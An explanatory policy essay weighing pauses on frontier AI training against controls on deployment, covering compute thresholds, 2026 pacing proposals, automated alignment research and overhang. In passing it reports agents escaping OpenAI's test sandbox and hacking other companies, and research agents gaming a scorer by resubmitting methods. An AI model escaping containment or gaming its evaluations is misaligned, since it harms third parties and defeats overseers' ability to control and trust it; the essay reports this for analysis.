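# Would pausing the training of larger AI models reduce risk, or do controls on deployment matter more?

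## What would a training pause stop, and what would a deployment control stop?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, a changing group of researchers, politicians and, more recently, the companies' own employees has argued that these models are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. Some want to halt the training of the next models, and others want to slow it. Other people think training is the wrong stage to intervene. They argue that a model on a company's servers hurts nobody until people use it, or until it runs with passwords, software tools and an internet connection.

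A training pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training models above some limit, for a set or open-ended time. A deployment control is any limit on who may use a model, for what, with what access and under what monitoring. The two apply at different points in a model's life. People often overlook this and argue about them as if they were competing answers to one question, which causes much of the confusion.

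### From pretraining to use

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer sets up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Weeks or months later, the network has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but it is still a poor assistant.

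Reinforcement learning (RL) training comes next. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who credits AI's leaps in mathematics and hacking in 2026 mostly to more RL training on existing computer clusters.

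Testing comes next, when staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and unwanted tendencies. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, and at release, people outside the company get it. A company can release a model by keeping it on its own computers and letting customers send requests, which allows the company to monitor what they do and cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run or alter and nobody can take back. Inference is running a model to produce answers or actions. How much a running model can affect depends on its access, meaning the tools, credentials, networks and data it can reach.

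In practice the stages overlap. Developers test half-trained versions, and RL training often means giving the model real tools in a practice environment.

| Stage | Limit on training | Deployment control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Stops a run from starting, or from passing a set size | Nothing to control yet |
| RL training | Applies if the rule counts this stage as well as pretraining | Limits the tools and networks open to the model while it practises |
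| Testing | A bad result can trigger a halt to further training | Sealed test environments, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | No direct effect on a finished model | Limits which staff may use the model, with what credentials and for what work |
| Release | No direct effect on a finished model | Approval before release, restricted groups of users, unpublished weights |
| Use with tools | No direct effect on a finished model | Identity checks, permissions, monitoring, suspension |

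A training pause would not take finished models away from whoever has them now, and even a strict deployment control would not stop the next training run. The line between training and deployment is less clear when a company uses its own model internally, because one of the main things companies now do with a new model is build the next one.

Anthropic's measures of late 2026 show how training pauses and deployment controls can overlap. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company said on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. It also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve later models. Only the delay to pretraining is strictly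 a training pause. The 14-day wait is a deployment control because it restricts what staff may do with a finished model, but its whole purpose is to slow the development of later models.

### Counting training compute

Most proposals to limit training need some measure of size, and the usual one is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A rough formula for pretraining is

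training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model on the token takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) would require 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in 1.5 million seconds, or a little over 17 days.

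If the model then goes through RL training, in which it writes a trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, this stage adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP, because writing takes two operations per parameter per token and learning takes six. The total is then 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a rule or ban applies) of 6.5 × 10²⁴ would allow the model if regulators counted only pretraining, but stop it if they counted both stages. Which stages the rule counts matters a lot, given how much of the recent gain Hammond attributes to RL training.

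A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a thirty-billionth of the compute used to pretrain it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks, while its use is split into many small jobs. Regulating compute appeals to people who want a pause largely because training runs give a government something large to look for.

### What people have meant by a pause

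In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found that they could not agree on what a pause was. He sorted their positions into a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause at all. These categories are still a useful start, but they need to be broadened to cover later proposals.

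A simple pause lasts a fixed number of months. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which has gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strong enough to make complying systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general. The letter also called for measures beyond a training pause, including watermarking, liability for harm and a system of auditing.

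Alexander reports that the organisers of the debate could find nobody to argue for the six-month pause, partly because most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would have expired before it prevented anything.

The letter also left "more powerful" undefined. Participants in the debate gave it a workable meaning by proposing that governments ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4 and enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. This is a cap rather than a halt. While it was in force, companies could keep training models below the limit and could put existing models to new uses, perhaps under a regulator.

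The surgical pause is meant to come just before dangerous AI arrives, when a delay would help most, and to last no longer than the lead that careful developers have over careless ones. Alexander concedes that nobody may know when that moment is near or how long the lead is. A pause triggered by a danger sign avoids part of this problem, because developers would wait until they observed the sign instead of forecasting when the danger will arrive.

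Several companies have promised triggered pauses of this kind. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted their promises in a letter to them, which Zvi reproduces. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outran its safety procedures, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders said the time to pause had come and demanded that the companies do so immediately. Zvi adds that OpenAI had just invoked its critical threshold for a model named Astra, but had responded by locking the model down and had no interest in an extended pause. The same threshold can therefore lead to a deployment control or a halt to training, depending on who interprets the promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)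 also reports an actual halt to training at OpenAI, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was forced by a security breach by the company's own agents in July 2026.

An indefinite pause lasts until a condition is met rather than until a set date. In the regulatory version, which David Manheim argued for in 2023, the condition is that a government has set up an agency to examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Such an agency might test whether a model can hack computers or spread copies of itself. People who expect models to deceive their examiners, or to be dangerous even during testing, favour a total stop.

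The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes an indefinite pause. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025 and names Steve Bannon as another signatory. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Proof of safety would therefore not lift the ban without public consent. The prohibition covers a kind of system that does not yet exist, and the statement gives no FLOP threshold or stage of training, so anyone enforcing it would first have to decide which training runs might lead to superintelligence.

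### Pacing, and the option to pause

Pacing, which became a slogan in 2026, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting training altogether. In a post that Zvi quotes, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to refusing to bolt on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he and most of his fellow supporters had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. One contributor to the same exchange admitted to having no idea how to measure that rate.

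The rocket engine in the comparison is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also has a standing test in which a model must make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. People still chose the problems and judged which results to trust. These are a company's figures about its own product, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they support the narrower point that internal deployment now feeds back into training.

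Based on this, Anthropic asked only that the world have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to use that option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The March 2023 letter specified a length but no trigger, and the 2025 statement has conditions for lifting a pause but no adjudicator. In Fortune, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause, rather than the option of one.

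On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Nolan (2026) accurately reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

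By September the requests were getting more urgent. On the 4th, a letter from the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). On the 12th, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express quotes him as open to limits on training compute, on the nature of training runs and on the internal use of AI to improve AI, a list that covers both training and deployment. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called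 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic in June, the employees in July and Amodei in September made the three best-known appeals of 2026, and none of them asked for an immediate halt. Sanders did, so anyone who cites all four as support for "a pause" is combining different requests.

### The rival view

People who would put deployment controls first point out that the same weights can be harmless or dangerous depending on who holds them and what the model can access. Fraud, hacking and surveillance require a user, or at least a running system with access, and existing models are good enough for much of this. In 2023 the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell criticised the pause letter for ignoring present misuse in favour of hypothetical future threats, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's own evidence lends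 the argument some support. The company reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of one security project. Pausing all training the next day would not have reduced that model's ability to find them or settled who should be allowed to use it.

Harm can arise at one stage of a model's development or use and be best prevented at another. If someone made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the harm would arise in use, after release, but the best remedy might be to remove certain papers from the pretraining data or never to train so capable a model. In the OpenAI breach of July 2026, by Axios' account, agents under test escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies. No rule on release could have prevented that harm, because it arose before release, but tighter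 limits on the agents' network access might have done so without a halt to training. Showing when harm occurs is therefore not enough to settle the case for either a training pause or deployment controls.

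## How could a training pause reduce risk, and what might it cost?

Pausing training leaves existing models in place, so it can improve safety only through what people do before the next ones arrive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, sets out the basic case in a 2026 essay. He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that if developers build a much more capable generation before they know how to control it, people could lose control permanently. He thinks anyone who accepts this as a realistic possibility but rules out a serious slowdown has no plan for surviving it.

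This is a good argument for being able to stop, but it offers little guidance on when to stop or for how long. It also assumes that developers would use the extra time to improve safety.

### What people could do with the time

The obvious use of the time gained by a pause is alignment research, which tries to make models reliably do what their developers and users intend. Amodei would also use the time to run the laboratories better, do more testing, and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The time needed depends on who does the work. Carlsmith points out that human alignment researchers are few and slow, so they would need a very long time to solve a hard version of the problem. AI systems could do far more of the work in a year, but only if the pause leaves researchers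 enough chips and lets them use capable models. A ban strict enough to stop all frontier work would also stop this AI-assisted research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, doubt that people of present intelligence can solve the problem. They would use the time to produce more intelligent people, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Disagreements like this are a large part of why people use "pause" to mean anything from months to decades.

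Governments and defenders could use the time as well. Legislatures are slow, and a pause would let them write rules for models that exist instead of guessing about the next ones. Software companies could repair flaws that current models have already found before stronger models reach attackers. Neither use requires a breakthrough in alignment, so this extra time is perhaps the most dependable benefit of a pause. A pause would not stop people from misusing existing models in the meantime, and Carlsmith thinks the danger of a biological catastrophe may well rise while defences lag.

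A pause would also limit how many dangerous models thieves could steal, a point Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stressed in late 2023. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it has the model for good. Thieves can also improve the model later with better fine-tuning or new tools, so tests at the time of the theft don't show how dangerous it will become. Karnofsky thought security at the laboratories was well short of what such models needed and would take years to fix. A thief can ignore rules on release and use, so theft is one of the clearest reasons to limit training itself.

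Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky could not rule out that a modest step beyond the models of 2023 would be enough. He wanted developers to pause until they could see how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, go that far, and then pause again. Carlsmith describes a similar process, in which each new level of capability has to meet a safety standard before work on the next one begins.

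All of this relies on tests that can tell safe models from unsafe ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a developer who tests a finished system repeatedly before launching it. He assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails any one test 20% of the time. Such tests identify terrible systems fairly well but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, a developer who lets the launch date depend on the results does better in the model than one who fixes the date beforehand.

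### Partial pauses

Karnofsky's ideal pause was worldwide and legally binding, and it covered new chips and better algorithms as well as larger training runs. He did not expect to get it. Campaigning for a pause might instead produce a partial one, in which some countries stop and researchers move to the others. Or it might produce a ban on only large training runs, so that progress leaps ahead when the ban ends. The rules might also have so many loopholes that only the most careful developers obey them, while less careful ones continue.

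He thought, for example, that a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best models at the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and no agreement abroad, because it would show other governments how seriously the US took the danger. He thought it would be bad to issue an executive order that the next change of government would probably undo, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

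In practice, Karnofsky worked to get companies to agree in advance on the conditions under which they would stop. People who think the danger is remote can agree to this too, since they don't expect the conditions to arise. But the companies interpret these promises themselves, as OpenAI did with its critical threshold in 2026.

### Does alignment research need frontier models?

In the 2023 debate on pausing, the AI researcher Nora Belrose disputed the idea that more time would help alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see how it fails, fix it and try again. Belrose argued that a pause would break this loop by leaving alignment researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test ideas on. She described the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a kind of accidental pause. Researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they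 wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and in her view they made almost no progress. She thought progress came afterwards, when OpenAI and Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn hard-to-control large language models into helpful assistants. In this method, a model learns from people's judgements of its answers.

The history supports her on one point, that alignment research did much better once researchers had systems to align. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because very few people worked on alignment before 2020 and the systems they cared about did not exist. A pause today would leave researchers with agents to study that can work for hours unsupervised and that sometimes cheat, deceive and hack.

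Amodei makes the same distinction. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose's premise that researchers need capable models therefore supports slowing down now that they have them. It still counts against a pause so long that researchers would learn all they can from those models.

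Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers first have artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI about as capable as people across the board) but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system, test it in confinement and get its help with the work. He guesses at weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and slower gains after that. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years at that point, and in some scenarios to hurry to reach it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on his guess about the pace of progress. It also requires companies to recognise when they have reached that point and to have a system they can study safely. Agents escaped from OpenAI's locked test environment in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt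 that companies could study such a system safely.

The amount of time needed is just as uncertain. Amodei gives no calculation for his figure of a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He also warns that a pause can delay dangerous capabilities by far less than its own length. His group estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays them by only two or three days.

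### What AI researchers can do with a week

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, a short delay is worth more than it was in 2023. The best evidence on this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

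Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, picked a training method, and used it to retrain a small open-weight model on a single chip for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability. The agents could read each other's results before trying again. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvement was real.

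In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' top-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held when the researchers applied chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The gap looks widest on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%.

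The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in computing and a human $150, so a laboratory could buy a great deal of this work during even a short pause. In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents closed 97% of the performance gap on one measurable alignment problem in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

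Chen and colleagues also tried using a finished model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a laboratory would need during a pause. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the early Opus to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

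All this concerns failures that someone already knows how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about the others, because an automated researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed where people can't reliably check the answer. Current models are not good judges of such work either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident verdicts. The best model agreed with the verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

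In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models an easier task. They took experiment designs from published papers, planted a flaw in a copy of each, and asked the models which version was sounder. Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% right. Models tended to prefer a flawed design when it looked more specific or conventional. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, since a human check found about 86% of the items valid.

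Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. They think an agent more determined to cheat could tamper with the scoring. They also expect alignment research to improve more slowly than capability research, because the harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and testing each remedy would then take days too.

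Together, these results make a delay look more valuable, but they also change its purpose. Agents can get through short, checkable experiments in a week whether or not anyone pauses. They can't speed up long trials by the same amount, or replace the human judgement needed to decide whether a result means anything. The extra months would give researchers time to run those trials and make those judgements.

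### What waiting costs

Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, so every year of delay means deaths that it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day. Amodei, who is asking for a slower pace of AI development, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them anyway. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. Suppose also that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, then it raises life expectancy when

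(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97%.

This is a break-even point, not a level of risk he recommends. It depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would drop to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. In his fuller models, where safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, and it gets longer when people are averse to risk or care less about the distant future. Launching early makes more sense when safety progress is either very slow, because waiting gains so little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

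The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith has a more specific objection: Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and extinction would also cost all the generations after them. (Bostrom says openly that he leaves those generations to later work.)

Carlsmith estimates that each year of waiting does less harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.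 For the same reason, he criticises campaigners who would continue a pause until someone proves AI safe, however slowly the risk is falling.

The case for hurrying probably rests mostly on the lives AI could save through medicine, and less on the income it could add. In Charles Jones's 2024 growth model, AI makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, how long to run such an AI depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value to people, and the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also saves lives.

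Enforcing a pause has its own risks, and Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can forbid a training run without owning any AI, just as an aviation authority approves aircraft without building them. No comparable neutral regulator exists between countries, so one government or a single joint project could end up controlling both the rules and the technology. Democracies might also give up a lead to authoritarian states.

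### Risk per year and risk per step

Some risks build up over time, while others come from a particular change. A heart patient awaiting surgery runs a small risk every day until the operation and a large one during it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the first kind state risk and the second step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risk. If dangers such as nuclear war carry a total risk of 0.1% a year, 20 years of exposure adds up to about 2%, and reaching safety in ten years would halve that. Five new technologies that each carry a one-off 2% risk add up to nearly 10%, whether they arrive over ten years or fifty.

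Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of growth and existential risk, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, is the best-known argument that moving faster can be safer. As Bostrom summarizes the early version, humanity is in a dangerous period because it is rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth may raise the risk for a while, but it shortens that period and can improve humanity's chances in the long run.

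The argument is only partly convincing when applied to a pause on AI. It concerns growth in general, but the training of frontier models can slow while the rest of the economy keeps growing and spending on safety. The argument applies best to state risk, whereas much of the danger from AI is step risk, which depends on how well people have prepared for it. Waiting reduces total risk as long as each additional year lowers step risk by more than it adds in state risk.

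That rule does not lead to endless caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the two kinds of risk, and its author was surprised by how easily it produced results in which humanity should rationally accept a risk of a few per cent.

### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Suppose that training the next models now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of preparation multiplies that risk by e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. After a two-year pause, the training risk is 0.20 × e^(−0.5), or about 12.1%. Suppose also that waiting adds 1 percentage point of risk from other dangers. If nothing else changes, the pause lowers the total risk from 20% to 13.1%, so it is worth it.

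Now suppose that, because of the pause, a less careful rival takes the lead with probability q, and that the rival's models carry a 35% risk. The total with a pause is then

0.01 + (1 − q) × 0.121 + q × 0.35.

At q = 10% this comes to 15.4%, still well below 20%. At q = 50% it is 24.6%, and the pause has made things worse. The two options are equal when

q = (0.20 − 0.01 − 0.121) / (0.35 − 0.121) ≈ 0.30.

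So the pause stops helping once the chance of handing over the lead passes about 30%. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, and the exact calculation gives 31%.) Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point as follows.

| Assumption changed | Pause stops helping when q passes |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Preparation works half as fast | 18% |
| Preparation works twice as fast | 42% |
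| Rival's risk is 25% | 53% |
| Rival's risk is 50% | 18% |
| Other dangers add 0.2% over the two years | 34% |
| Other dangers add 3% over the two years | 21% |
| Risk without a pause is 5% | 3% |
| Rival's risk falls as fast as the careful developer's | 76% |

The case for a pause depends heavily on the starting risk. Someone who puts it at 5% should drop the pause at the first serious sign of a rival. Differing estimates of this risk probably explain more of the disagreement about pausing than any dispute over tactics. The speed of preparation also matters a great deal, because a pause that achieves nothing only adds risk, whatever the rival does. The background danger matters less, at least near the 0.1% a year that Carlsmith assumes.

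In the last row of the table, the careful developer publishes its safety methods and the rival adopts them. The rival's risk then also falls, to about 21%, and the pause can still reduce overall risk with up to a 76% chance of losing the lead. Sharing safety research therefore makes a pause much less likely to backfire.

The same numbers show why people disagree about how long a pause should last. With no rival, and with other dangers at 0.5% a year, waiting lowers total risk for about nine years, until preparation is removing only half a percentage point a year. Bostrom instead compares life expectancies, with 40 years left without advanced AI and 1,400 if it goes well. On that comparison, the best delay is about three years, because people now alive are much more likely to die in a given year than civilisation is to end. Both figures generously assume that preparation never runs into diminishing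 returns.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Scientists have paused a line of research before. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and multiply it in bacteria. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories around the world to put off some of these experiments, including any that might give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody knew whether the danger was real. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under containment rules.

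The rules matched the precautions to the estimated hazard. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience without any known disaster.

The pause lasted about seven months and did not settle how dangerous the work was. It gave people time to agree on how to continue despite that uncertainty, and their agreement was closer to a deployment control than to a ban. This is more encouraging for supporters of a short pause with a definite task than for anyone who hopes that a pause will last until the science is settled.

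The conditions were unusually good, however. Berg's committee could name the experiments it feared, while an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Relatively few laboratories did the research, largely with public money, so the main funder could enforce the rules through its grants. No company had billions in yearly revenue at stake. Biologists could also test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and the result would still hold the following year. Frontier models tend to get better at escaping containment with every generation, so developers would have to rebuild the containment each time.

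## Would AI keep improving during a pause, or jump when it ended?

Most proposals for an AI pause limit the compute that goes into any one training run, rather than naming the experiments to stop, as Berg's committee did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a treaty with such a limit might end, and assumes that the limit will not pause AI development, even if it is below what companies commonly use. Better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

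Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same capability from less compute, would continue during a pause for as long as researchers could run experiments. A developer could train a model at the limit every few months, each time with a better network design, cleaner data or a more efficient way of adjusting the weights.

Factories would also keep making chips, and the chips would get faster each year. Developers could not use them for training runs above the limit, but they could use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments, or save them until the pause ended. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. By that estimate, the cluster that trained it could run more than a thousand copies at once.

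People would also get more out of the models they already had. They could give them better tools, let them work for longer, or have several copies check each other's answers. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that language models do better when they brainstorm, compare ideas and check their own work, and that faster chips make all of this cheaper. (Extra inference of this kind is also a way round a compute threshold.)

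### Effective compute

Researchers often combine chips and algorithms in a single measure:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency is set at 1 on a chosen date. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the compute, efficiency rises to 3, and a training run of the same size has three times the effective compute. Scharre (2024) projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, a frontier model might take about 1,000 times the physical compute of GPT-4, but about a million times the effective compute.

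Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Without a pause, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold over two years. If a two-year cap holds physical compute constant, better algorithms alone still raise effective compute 3 × 3 = 9-fold. If developers keep accumulating chips at the old rate during the cap, they can train with 4 × 4 = 16 times as much physical compute when it ends. Effective compute then jumps from 9 to 144 times its starting level, the level it would have reached without the pause.

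Algorithms might improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers could not test ideas in very large runs. The table also shows what happens if efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year, and if chip production stops as well. The last column gives the time unpaused progress would have taken to get from the post-pause level to 144.

| Two-year scenario | Effective compute as the pause ends | Jump when the cap lifts | Level after the jump | Delay that remains |
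|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 144 | None | 144 | None |
| Cap on training compute | 9 | 16-fold | 144 | None |
| Cap, slower algorithms | 2.9 | 16-fold | 46 | 5 to 6 months |
| Cap, no new chips | 9 | None | 9 | 13 months |
| Cap, slower algorithms, no new chips | 2.9 | None | 2.9 | 19 months |

Under the plain cap, models after two years of "pause" are about where they would have been after 11 months without one. Researchers get extra time, but with weaker models, and the whole delay disappears the day the cap lifts. Stopping chip production affects the lasting delay far more than slowing algorithmic progress does. The table slightly overstates this difference because it assumes that all growth in compute comes from new chips. In practice, a company could also devote a larger share of its existing chips to one run, or extend the run.

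Published estimates are close to these invented rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute used for notable models. For algorithmic progress, it cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023 and gives its own estimate of about 2.1-fold. With the earlier estimate, effective compute would grow 135-fold in two years without a pause and 8-fold under a cap. With the paper's own estimate, it would grow 74-fold without a pause and 4.4-fold under a cap. In either case, lifting the cap after two years would allow a 17-fold jump. The published rates all describe years before AI did much of the research.

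### The argument from overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, money or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. Belrose considered the possibility of an overhang one of the strongest reasons not to pause. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps, which leave developers no small steps to learn from. A 16-fold increase in compute could produce such a jump.

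She also thought governments would find chip research politically harder to stop than AI training, because chips have many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold in twenty years. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted governments would manage it. She expected a political fight over when to end the pause, with pressure to end it quickly as countries outside it caught up.

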